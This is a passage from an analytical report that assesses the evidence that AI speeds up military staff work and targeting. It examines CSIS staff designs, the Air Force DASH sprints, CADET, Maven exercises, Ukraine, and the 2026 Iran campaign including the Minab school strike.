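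The Networked Staff, which draws on Bruno Latour, keeps the existing staff functions but gives each a small team and its own agent. The intelligence agent passes likely enemy moves to the fires agent, which checks them against available ammunition and drafts a strike plan. People review the results. The design can break down if the links between agents fail.

In the Relational Staff, inspired by Harrison White, several clusters of agents each produce a complete plan within seconds. One might plan to defend an area while another plans to attack first. The commander compares the plans and chooses one. This design needs the fewest people, but it depends heavily on a commander with enough experience to ask the right questions.

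The Adaptive Staff follows Andrew Abbott and organizes people around planning, execution and assessment. A small staff guides a planning agent, and operations agents adjust its plan to match supplies and enemy movements. The results shape the next version. The plan never becomes final, which helps when conditions change but can leave units unsure which version to follow.

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on military doctrine, staff history and the three theorists into Donovan. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. Officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten each. The language models also scored the designs. The Adaptive Staff averaged 4.39, the Relational Staff 3.90 and the Networked Staff 3.59, but the Relational Staff scored highest in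 the landing scenario, with 4.60.

These scores are weak evidence and cannot support the report's claim that smaller staffs produce more viable options faster than larger ones, because no staff of any design planned an operation and the models did not score a traditional staff. Each design received 90 scores, but repeated answers from three language models are not 90 independent observations. The statistically significant differences show only that the models preferred one description to another fairly consistently. The figures also contain an error, because the Adaptive Staff's averages for the three scenarios are 4.07, 4.40 and 4.23, and no weighting that counts them about equally gives the reported 4.39. The simple average is 4.23, which would still put it first.

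Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative. Their main recommendation, which is a good one, is that the Pentagon run several years of war games that test competing staff designs against the same scenarios, and report the results to Congress. Outside evaluators would be especially useful because the proposal has commercial connections. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes Donovan, and the Pentagon's AI office funded the report. An article in War on the Rocks that also calls for a new staff structure discloses that two of its three authors are Scale AI executives.

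### A brigade loses its link

Suppose a brigade must cross a river by noon so that the rest of its division can follow. A model at division headquarters has assigned the crossing points, artillery and bridging equipment, and it updates the plan every few minutes. At 8:00 jamming cuts the brigade's link to headquarters. At 8:30 the brigade's own drone finds enemy tanks opposite the main crossing. The table is based on the assumption that the agents in the three CSIS designs run on the division's computers.

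| Way of organizing command | What the brigade can still do | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Central direction | Follow the last order, or stop | Permission to change the plan |
| Networked Staff | Have each small team plan its own part by hand | The agents that joined the parts together |
| Relational Staff | Choose among plans made before 8:00 | New plans, and enough people to write one |
| Adaptive Staff | Revise the last plan using its own scouts' reports | The feedback that kept the plan current |
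| Mission command without AI | Move to another crossing that serves the same purpose | Contact with its neighbors and the division's artillery |
| Mission command with local software | Do the same, after comparing crossings within minutes | A current picture of the enemy beyond its own sensors |

The three CSIS designs do much better if their agents run on the brigade's own computers, and Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend funding equipment that works when disconnected. They also warn that agents waiting for updates could slow the Adaptive Staff down. A simple rule would help, such as having agents plan with the available data after ten minutes without an update.

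The data on those computers would age at different rates. Pfaff divides military data into three layers. Foundational data, such as maps and policy, change slowly. Contextual data, which include supplies and the wider operation, change faster, and situational data from sensors change fastest. If enemy units stay in place for an hour on average, a position recorded just before the link failed has a 14% chance of being right two hours later. A supply record that stays accurate for two days on average has a 96% chance of still being right. After two hours without the link, the brigade can still use its software to compare riverbanks and fuel stocks, but it needs its own scouts to find the enemy.

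Delegation carries a risk in this example too. If the brigade moves to a crossing that its neighbor was planning to use, both may arrive at once and block the road. The division can reduce this risk by naming alternative crossings in advance and saying which unit has priority at each. It also needs a rule for what to do when the link returns, because a model that still has the 8:00 plan may generate an order sending the brigade back toward the tanks.

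### Whether software can carry intent

Software can easily pass on the words of a commander's intent, and it can often check a plan against them. For the captain ordered to hold the bridge, a language model could probably identify an enemy force at the ford as a threat to the purpose of the order. Cases the commander never addressed are harder. If holding the bridge would mean losing most of the company, the captain has to judge how much the crossing is worth.

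Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest giving agents a commander's own reference library, including historical cases and an essay on how the commander expects to fight. This might work for familiar problems. Pfaff adds that a system would need to represent both the world as it is and the change the commander wants, along with legal, ethical and material limits. Wilcox and Metcalf think mission command cannot be automated, and Johnson's case for human command supports that view.

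An army could test how well software interprets a commander's intent without settling the philosophical argument. It could write fifty situations that an order does not cover, ask the commander what a subordinate should do in each, and compare the commander's answers with those of captains and the software. Captains also misread intent, so the army should judge the software by the same standard.

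Even software that misread intent no more often than the average captain could be more dangerous. Suppose ten captains each misread the intent one time in ten, independently of one another. The chance that six or more get it wrong is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten follow one model with the same error rate, the chance that they all get it wrong is 1 in 10. Captains with the same training are not fully independent, so the real difference is smaller, but a force that relies on one model to interpret intent still loses some protection against a shared mistake.

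Trust between officers is also harder to transfer to software. A captain who takes a risk within the colonel's intent expects the colonel to stand by that decision, and the colonel expects the captain to answer for it. Software can record who decided what, but it can't take on either officer's responsibility.

### Skills that staffs stop practicing

A staff learns about an operation by planning it. Officers who have argued over the routes know why they rejected the northern one and can adapt quickly when the southern one floods. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the military saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and acknowledge that using agents puts the value of planning at risk. Wilcox and Metcalf say good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally. In their second exercise, on 18 July 2025, a team adopted a plan from Donovan that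 ignored resource limits, and took thirty minutes to discover the flaw.

Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people who rely on AI may lose cognitive skills and find them hard to recover when needed. A reliable system can make this worse because people have fewer reasons to step in. Pfaff compares the danger to a story about the ancient Natufians, who hunted the largest male gazelles until the herd produced smaller animals and was no longer a good source of food. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how quickly military staffs lose planning skills.

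Judging by the figures in the first table, a captain's loss of skill could go unnoticed. Suppose headquarters uses AI and decides when the link works, which is 80% of the time, and an unaided captain decides when it doesn't. Together they succeed about 70% of the time. If lack of practice cuts the captain's chance of being right from 70% to 50%, the overall success rate falls only to 67%. But when the link is down, success falls from 64% to 46%, and the enemy will try to jam the link when the decision matters most.

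Some staff skills, such as retyping reports, are not worth keeping, and the time saved could go into training. A brigade that loses its link still needs to plan a move, estimate fuel and question an intelligence assessment, so those skills are worth keeping. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting AI, and that units use training to push models until they fail. Jensen, in The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), wants officers to learn how AI agents work and how to build them.

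Staffs also need regular exercises without computers, because knowing how to build an agent will not help much when the computers are down. A unit could time its staff and have outsiders grade the plans before it adopts the software, then repeat the test each year with the link cut. Officers change posts every few years, so without such practice a headquarters could soon have nobody who has planned an operation by hand.

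## Experiments and exercises that measured decision speed

The US Air Force has run the most direct public tests of whether AI speeds up staff work, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, programmers from several companies and one military team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them with targets. The battle managers work through simulated battles, and the Air Force compares what people and software produce.

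The tests follow the Transformational Model, an Air Force scheme that breaks battle management into separate decisions. Each of the three 2025 sprints covered only one decision. This makes the results easier to interpret, but no sprint timed a whole decision cycle.

### DASH 1: possible actions

The April 2025 sprint covered a decision that the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". The software had to suggest possible, permissible and desirable actions in response to something on the battlefield, such as an enemy launcher or a stranded crew. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the Air Force's own account of the sprint. Four company teams and a military team built the tools. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment, then a different but similar one with the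 new software.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, reported from an initial analysis that people with the software decided in a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives examples of these solutions, from striking an enemy target to refueling friendly planes. Cannon said machine errors were "on par with human error". The error rate fell considerably if he meant the number of errors, but stayed the same if he meant the rate.

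The crews always used the software second, when they already knew the simulator and the type of problem, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster within two weeks, but no crew did the runs in the opposite order, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The number of dilemmas handled also rose much less than decision time fell. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is for people using the software and the other is for the software itself. The scenario may also have run out of dilemmas, or deciding may have taken up only about 60% of the time spent on each one. In the latter case, by the bottleneck formula, making decisions seven times faster would only roughly double the number of dilemmas handled. The twofold figure would be more useful to a commander with a queue of problems.

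### DASH 2: weapons for targets

In a July 2025 Air Force experiment, six company teams and one military team watched crews choose, unaided, the best available weapon system to destroy a given target, then built tools to help them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people alone, and matched their accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. Officials said that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%, but that figure is a forecast.

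Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiment, was less enthusiastic. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Claude partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks.

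His criticism does not necessarily contradict the official claim that accuracy matched human performance, because people under time pressure also make bad plans. But it shows that plans as accurate as a hurried crew's may still not be accurate enough to act on.

Breaking Defense calculated from the general's figures that the software was 400 times faster, measured by throughput. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Neither figure includes the time an officer needs to choose a plan.

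Checking every option would erase the time saved. The 6,000 solutions work out at 300 per problem, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to review them. It would be more sensible to stop at the first plan that works. If 70% of the plans are valid and each check takes two minutes, this would take about three minutes on average, still five times faster than the 16 minutes people needed.

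This assumes that the officer catches the mistakes, but the errors in DASH 2 were subtle. If the officer misses half the flawed plans, about 18% of the plans that pass the check will be flawed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, recommends starting with narrow uses where people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. Choosing a weapon for a target is probably one of them, since an experienced officer who knows the weather would notice the cloud problem.

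### DASH 3: whole plans

The sprint in September 2025 had the most striking results. Seven teams again built software, this time to generate complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem. They had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship.

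According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software produced plans in less than a minute, while people typically needed around 19 minutes. The judges considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

If these figures hold up, the improvement in plan quality matters more than the speed. In the earlier launcher example, saving 18 minutes raised the number of successful strikes by about a third, while raising the share of valid plans from 48% to 97% would double it.

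However, the 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is typical of human work. Choosing the top scorer after the results are known overstates how good it is. Suppose all seven tools are equally good, each right 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The top score will average nearly 90% through luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the average tool may have done much worse than the best one. A fair comparison would be between the average tool and the average crew, or between the best of each.

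The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, called the recommendations "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95% or more. He may have been using a different average or timing a different part of the work.

Ohlund discussed other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not the naval, space or electronic parts of the task, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data. The people and the software both received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons statistics.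 People sometimes forgot this material under pressure, but the best software did not.

Commanders can learn something useful from this about crises, when staffs face unfamiliar problems with too little time, but much less about work a staff has trained for, where the gap would probably be smaller.

Before the test, the company with the best tool put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. The reported time of less than a minute excludes this work. If such preparation takes 40 hours and a staff then makes 100 plans, it adds 24 minutes to each plan and eliminates the speed advantage. Over 1,000 plans, it adds only 2.4 minutes to each. Preparing data therefore makes sense for a long campaign with stable formats, but much less sense for a sudden crisis with new allies and new equipment.

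Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it. Organizers announced some effects manually, such as airfield closures and delays. This may have kept the software from making the kind of mistake General Claude had described. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, and said it was still watching for them.

Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making this one instant would save less than 8% of the time. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, thought some of the software's output amounted to "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. Even a valid plan may need an officer to finish it, which also takes time.

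Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams would be able to outperform people or machines working alone. This claim is central to AI-enabled command, but the published DASH 3 figures do not test it, because they compare software with people and include no separate score for plans that people and software made together.

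### Joining the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger test, MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which combined the three decisions from the previous year. One tool suggested actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the supporting aircraft and timing needed for a full plan. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that software from different companies could exchange data through an "orchestrator", a shared program built by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Space Force members joined the crews, and developers sat directly behind them to make changes.

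Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, gave the only figures for speed. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and with the tool completed five or six in that time. One officer's recollection is weak evidence, and his team had also had an extra week of practice. But the ten minutes or so per tasking that his figures imply is probably more realistic than the figures in seconds, because it covers several steps and seems to include people's own work. The five- or sixfold gain is also close to the sevenfold gain from DASH 1, the other figure that covers people working with software.

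Errors can compound when the tools are linked, a risk that the single-step tests could not reveal. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time. A battle manager who checks the result after each step can catch a mistake before the next tool uses it, but each check takes time.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier successes. He gave no rates for speed or validity. Henley reports a remarkable increase in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week. Better software, more practiced crews or both could explain it.

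Another DASH followed in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). The teams built tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Henley describes baseline runs and runs with the companies' software, which is the right comparison, but gives no numerical results. In the scenarios, the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. Other software measured each trial and immediately showed the results to developers and crews. That helps developers improve their tools but can lead them to fit a tool to one scenario, so the final score should come from a scenario they have never seen.

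### Who judged the plans

The Air Force organized DASH 3, judged the plans itself, and hopes to use the software, so it has an interest in a good result. It does not appear to have published its scoring rules or said whether the judges knew which plans came from software. This matters because whether a plan is "viable and tactically valid" is often a matter of opinion. An officer who expects software to make strange mistakes may mark its plans down, and one impressed by a neat, complete printout may mark them up.

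The Air Force also does not appear to have published the full data from any sprint, including how many people took part or how many plans the judges scored. No participant appears to have published a dissenting account. The most critical remarks came from General Claude, who still supported the project. Participants who had a worse experience may have had no reason, or no permission, to talk to reporters.

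An older experiment, on a program called CADET, handled these problems much better. CADET turned a sketch of a ground operation into a detailed schedule for each unit. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) compares its schedules with those that human staffs had produced for five scenarios from US Army exercises. The researchers put both kinds into the same spreadsheet style so that the judges couldn't identify the software's work by its appearance. The judges, nine serving officers who were mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, gave the two kinds essentially the same marks.

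The researchers also counted the time people took to check the software's work. CADET ran for less than two minutes, and a person then reviewed and edited the result for about 20 minutes. Each schedule took 0.4 person-hours, one-fortieth of the roughly 16 that a human staff needed. Elapsed time would fall by less. If four officers shared the 16 hours equally, a commander would have waited four hours for their schedule, about 11 times as long as the 22 minutes for CADET's.

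Human review took up more than 90% of CADET's 22 minutes, so a faster computer would have saved almost no time. The DASH 3 problems were probably smaller and quicker to check. But if the plans had also needed 20 minutes of review, people with the software would have taken slightly longer than the 19 minutes people needed without it, though the better plans might still have been worth having.

More recent research has the same gap between producing options and choosing one. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that software can generate and evaluate alternatives fast enough to help during some ground battles. It does not settle how to group the results so that a commander can understand them, or how the commander should work with the system.

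### Twenty people and a cell of two thousand

The Army's best-known result comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force that helped develop the Maven Smart System. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020. John Cogbill, a general at the corps, told a conference that their initial aim was to find possible targets in wide-area surveillance data and pass them digitally to a weapon (MeriTalk, 2024). The exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

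Probasco (2024) states in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The earlier cell handled targets that had to be struck quickly, and many people regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it because the study does not give the number of targets, the time spent on each or the error rate for either group. Probasco set out to explain how the military and its contractors built Maven, not to measure how well it worked. Her team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the companies, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

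It is also unclear who each total includes. Probasco writes that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" the larger staff, while Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that it used them. If the 2,000 included people who ran sensors or supported the wider air campaign, the corps' total should include the equivalent people. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, for example. Adding only 180 supporting staff to the corps' 20 would reduce the advantage from a hundredfold to a still impressive tenfold.

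The 2003 cell also faced an enemy who could hide, move and shoot back, whereas Scarlet Dragon used practice targets. Satellites, networks and weapons improved in the two decades between them. Some of the saving would have happened with ordinary digital tools and no AI.

Even taken at face value, the result mainly shows that fewer people could produce the same output, which does not mean that any one target took less time. A smaller staff could still be a great advantage in war, because a headquarters of 20 is much easier to hide and move than one of 2,000. The Army's figure of 1,000 decisions an hour, which counts targets dismissed as well as chosen, is a goal and not a result of the exercises.

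*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the corps. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. It could still find more objects than the analysts because it can process far more images. If it searched ten times as many images, with the same number of objects in each, it would find about seven times as many objects. Someone would then have to remove more false detections.

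The exercises did help soldiers find such weaknesses. Some noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The 90-day cycle of development and exercises made this much easier than it would be with software the Army tests once and then buys. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could target rather than by whether they finished parts of the software on schedule. That was a good way to avoid useless features, though judging by efficiency alone does not penalize mistakes made quickly.

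### War games with AI on one side

Robert Work's war game, in which less experienced officers with AI beat veterans, is promising but almost impossible to assess. Axios presents it as a sign that people and machines together can do better than either alone, but its account gives no date, number of players or scoring method. The account also doesn't mention machines playing alone, so it can't show that the teams were better than machines.

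The side with AI won despite having less experience, which strengthens the result. But its younger officers may also have been more comfortable with the computers or less attached to familiar tactics. Adding two more groups, veterans with AI and younger officers without it, would have separated the effect of the software from that of the people. The organizers would also have needed to repeat the game, because one side would have won even if the two were equally good.

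Results were less favorable in the Army War College's games of July 2025. In the 18 July exercise, the organizers at first discouraged the use of AI because of problems in earlier experiments, but the team turned to it as soon as they allowed it. The team took thirty minutes to find that the plan ignored resource limits, and even then one player said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. They also report that in an earlier experiment with staff officers, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long discussions.

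The delay is a reason to continue a test after the software produces a plan. Suppose software saves 18 minutes on every plan, but a hidden flaw adds 30 minutes whenever it occurs. The staff saves time on average as long as fewer than 60% of the plans contain the flaw. But this calculation counts only lost time. A unit that discovers a fuel shortage halfway across a river may not be able to start again, as a staff could in a game.

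### Designing a better test

A better test would measure the time from when a problem reaches the staff until a commander approves an order that units can carry out. It would also record the time spent preparing data beforehand and correcting mistakes afterward. This would show whether the software shortens the whole decision or mainly moves work to people outside the room.

Each crew should work both with and without the software, half of them starting with it and half without it. The organizers should swap the scenarios in the same way, so that practice and differences in difficulty affect both conditions about equally. They should also test the software alone, because only that would show whether people improve its plans or make them worse. Some problems should be familiar and others new, because DASH 3 showed mainly how people perform outside their training.

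Judges from outside the program should grade the plans without knowing who made them, as in the CADET experiment. The organizers could also include a few plans with deliberate errors, such as using an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. If the judges often miss these errors, their high marks for other plans are less reliable.

Expert opinion is still only a substitute for testing a plan, since a plan that looks good to a panel may fail as soon as an enemy reacts to it, while an untidy one may succeed. The organizers could run the approved plans in a simulation against a separate team free to hide, jam radios and feed the software false data. Ohlund has said that future sprints will continue to use game theory and problems with no perfect answer, which would be a step in this direction.

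Smaller differences take more plans to detect. By ordinary statistical standards, about a dozen independent plans from each side would be enough to detect the gap between 48% and 97%, while telling 85% from 90% would take nearly 700 from each. Plans from the same crew are not fully independent, so the organizers would also need many crews.

In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Brazilian fighter pilots assessed a system that answers questions about tactics without an internet connection. The assessment used five questions from one chapter of a manual, and the paper states that the panel was too small to compare the language models statistically. The pilots also judged whether the response time was appropriate compared with looking up the answer, which measures their satisfaction with the speed rather than how much time the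 system saved.

The Air Force could fix one weakness without another experiment by publishing the scores of every tool and crew in the earlier sprints. That would also help with the problem GAO found, that units were not sharing lessons from their experiments. Failed plans would be especially valuable to share, because other developers could test their own software on the same problems.

| Study | Measure | Baseline | Result | Main weakness |
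|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decision time, dilemmas handled, valid solutions | Crews without the tools | One-seventh of the time; more than twice the dilemmas; three times the valid solutions | Crews always used the tools second |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Speed, number and validity of weapon choices | Crews without the tools; three plans in about 16 minutes | Under 10 seconds; 30 times more options | Some plans would not work, and times exclude human review |
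| DASH 3, September 2025 | Planning time and validity | People; about 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool | Best software against typical human work on unfamiliar problems |
| MASH, May 2026 | Taskings completed | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | One officer's estimate |
| DASH, July 2026 | Performance of crews with and without the tools | Runs without the tools | No figures given | Nothing to compare |
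| CADET | Officers' grades and working time | Human staffs; about 16 person-hours | Similar grades; about 0.4 person-hours | Only five scenarios and nine judges |
| 18th Airborne Corps exercises | Staff needed for similar targeting performance | Iraq cell of 2003; more than 2,000 people | About 20 people | No performance data, and unclear who counts as staff |
| Work's war game | Which side did better | Veterans without AI | Less experienced officers with AI won | No details of players, scoring or number of games |
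| Army War College game, 18 July 2025 | Observers' account of planning with AI | None reported | A flawed plan misled the team for 30 minutes | One anecdote about an older model |

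## Faster targeting in recent wars

Unlike the Air Force's planning sprints, wars test the decision cycle against an enemy who moves, hides and shoots back. But wars are poor experiments because no army fights the same battle both with and without the software.

### Ukraine

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reduction that large is plausible, but it is harder to say how much of it AI produced, because Ukrainian forces also use tools that do not require machine learning. Small drones watch the front for much of the day, so a gun crew no longer has to wait for a patrol to report. Gunners use mapping applications on ordinary tablets to plot positions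 and calculate how to aim, and Ukraine's DELTA system puts reports from many units on a shared map.

An invented artillery strike shows how the credit might divide. All times are in minutes.

| Step | Scouts and radio | Drones and tablets | Drones, tablets and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Reporting its position | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Calculating the aim | 5 | 1 | 1 |
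| Firing and flight of the shell | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole cycle | 60 | 17 | 13 |

The cycle shrinks by 47 minutes, and AI accounts for four of them. AI would save much more time in an army that had plenty of drones but too few analysts to watch the video. If each recording waited 30 minutes for an analyst, drones and tablets alone would leave the cycle at 47 minutes, and software that cleared the queue would cut another 34. In either case, approval takes more than half of the remaining 13 minutes, so it is the obvious next step to shorten.

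The large gain that Bondar attributes to autonomous navigation in Ukrainian drones is in accuracy, and it does not depend on anyone deciding sooner.

### Counting targets in Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

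Most accounts give a figure of about 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours, but they don't all count the same thing. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg, counts strikes on more than 1,000 targets. CSIS also counts strikes, and credits Maven with helping to carry them out. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* counts targets that Maven "helped pick and prioritize", which are recommendations.

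Katrina Manson's figures instead measure Maven's capacity to process candidate targets, whatever people then decide about them. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. An official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, and the fivefold rise in capacity suggests that the official was describing throughput.

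In late March, the Trump administration put the number of targets struck at 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The White House put it at more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. CSIS estimated that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026).

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day without language models, 5,000 with them | Manson, in GZERO Media | Candidates that Maven could process |
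| About 1,000 on the first day | Tech Brew | Targets that Maven helped pick and rank |
| More than 1,000 on the first day | Los Angeles Times, CSIS | Targets struck |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | CSIS, in Al-Monitor | Targets struck |
| 11,000 by late March | Democracy Now! | Targets struck |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Arms Control Association | Targets struck |

None of these figures is the number of targets approved, so they don't show how many candidates people rejected. A target counted as "struck" may have survived or been the wrong target.

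The strike totals are good evidence of high throughput, but they suggest that language models did not make it possible. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, while Maven could reportedly process 5,000 a day. If most candidates were worth striking, the older capacity of 1,000 a day would have been enough for nearly the whole campaign, and the supply of aircraft and munitions limited the rate of strikes. If officers rejected 14 of every 15 candidates, the extra capacity was useful, but the quality of the candidates needs much closer scrutiny. The Pentagon's remark that the war showed a need for a better view of its munitions fits the first explanation somewhat better.

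CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Software is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because striking ten times as many targets also takes far more missiles, bombs and aircraft within range. In an article in Al-Monitor, AFP assumes that Maven was central to the pace. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell AFP how Maven had performed.

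There is a serious military case for striking many targets quickly at the start of a war. Pentagon planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, and mobile targets will start moving once the first bombs fall. Suppose every target on a list of 1,000 is mobile and stays put for six hours on average after the war begins. A force that spreads its strikes evenly over one day finds about 25% of them still in place, while one that takes ten days, at 100 strikes a day, finds 2.5%. This argument does not apply to fixed targets such as buildings.

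### How long each decision took

A thousand targets in a day is a throughput of one every 86 seconds. The cycle for any one target was far longer, because planners finalized the list in the last days of February and had kept some of the sites on file for years.

Several publications describe a dramatic fall in cycle time. Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* says it went from "hours to seconds" but gives no measurement, while Vision of Humanity writes of decisions that once took days. A search or a recommendation might take seconds, but the whole kill chain cannot. A Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, flies at roughly 880 kilometers an hour and needs more than half an hour to travel 500 kilometers.

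People involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab school strike gave Bloomberg a more specific and believable account. They said staff in earlier conflicts spent hours listing proposed targets and checking how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This made one step much faster, but for a fixed building it mostly saved staff time, since the building would still have been there a few hours later.

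Air Force Special Operations Command has a better example of a delay worth removing. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, described an AI tool to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May 2026. On the first day of the war, his staff saw that Iranian threats endangered Reaper drones and other aircraft. People would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get Top Secret intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's ground control station. A small team used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to the lower Secret level and deliver them in two to three seconds, with people supervising instead of handling every message.

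That makes this step at least 400 times faster. The time saved matters because a drone flying at 300 kilometers an hour covers 125 kilometers in 25 minutes, so it could reach a missile battery well before the old kind of warning reached the crew. The tool also removes one of the classification delays that GAO had found across the Pentagon's command systems.

Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. He may well be right, but the command has not published the data, and an aircraft that turns away after a warning might have survived anyway. Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft by then, an F-15E and an A-10, but that count does not show how many would have been lost without the tool. An outside assessment would also need to cover the tool's mistakes, since software that lowers the classification of intelligence could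 expose a secret source or leave out something a crew needs.

### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg. The news outlet Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there is no final figure.

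A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible for the school strike, which NPR has confirmed, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. A fuller investigation began in March, and its findings went to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also describes bills in both houses of Congress that would force the report's release. Because the report has not been released, most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously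 and may have had their own reasons for doing so.

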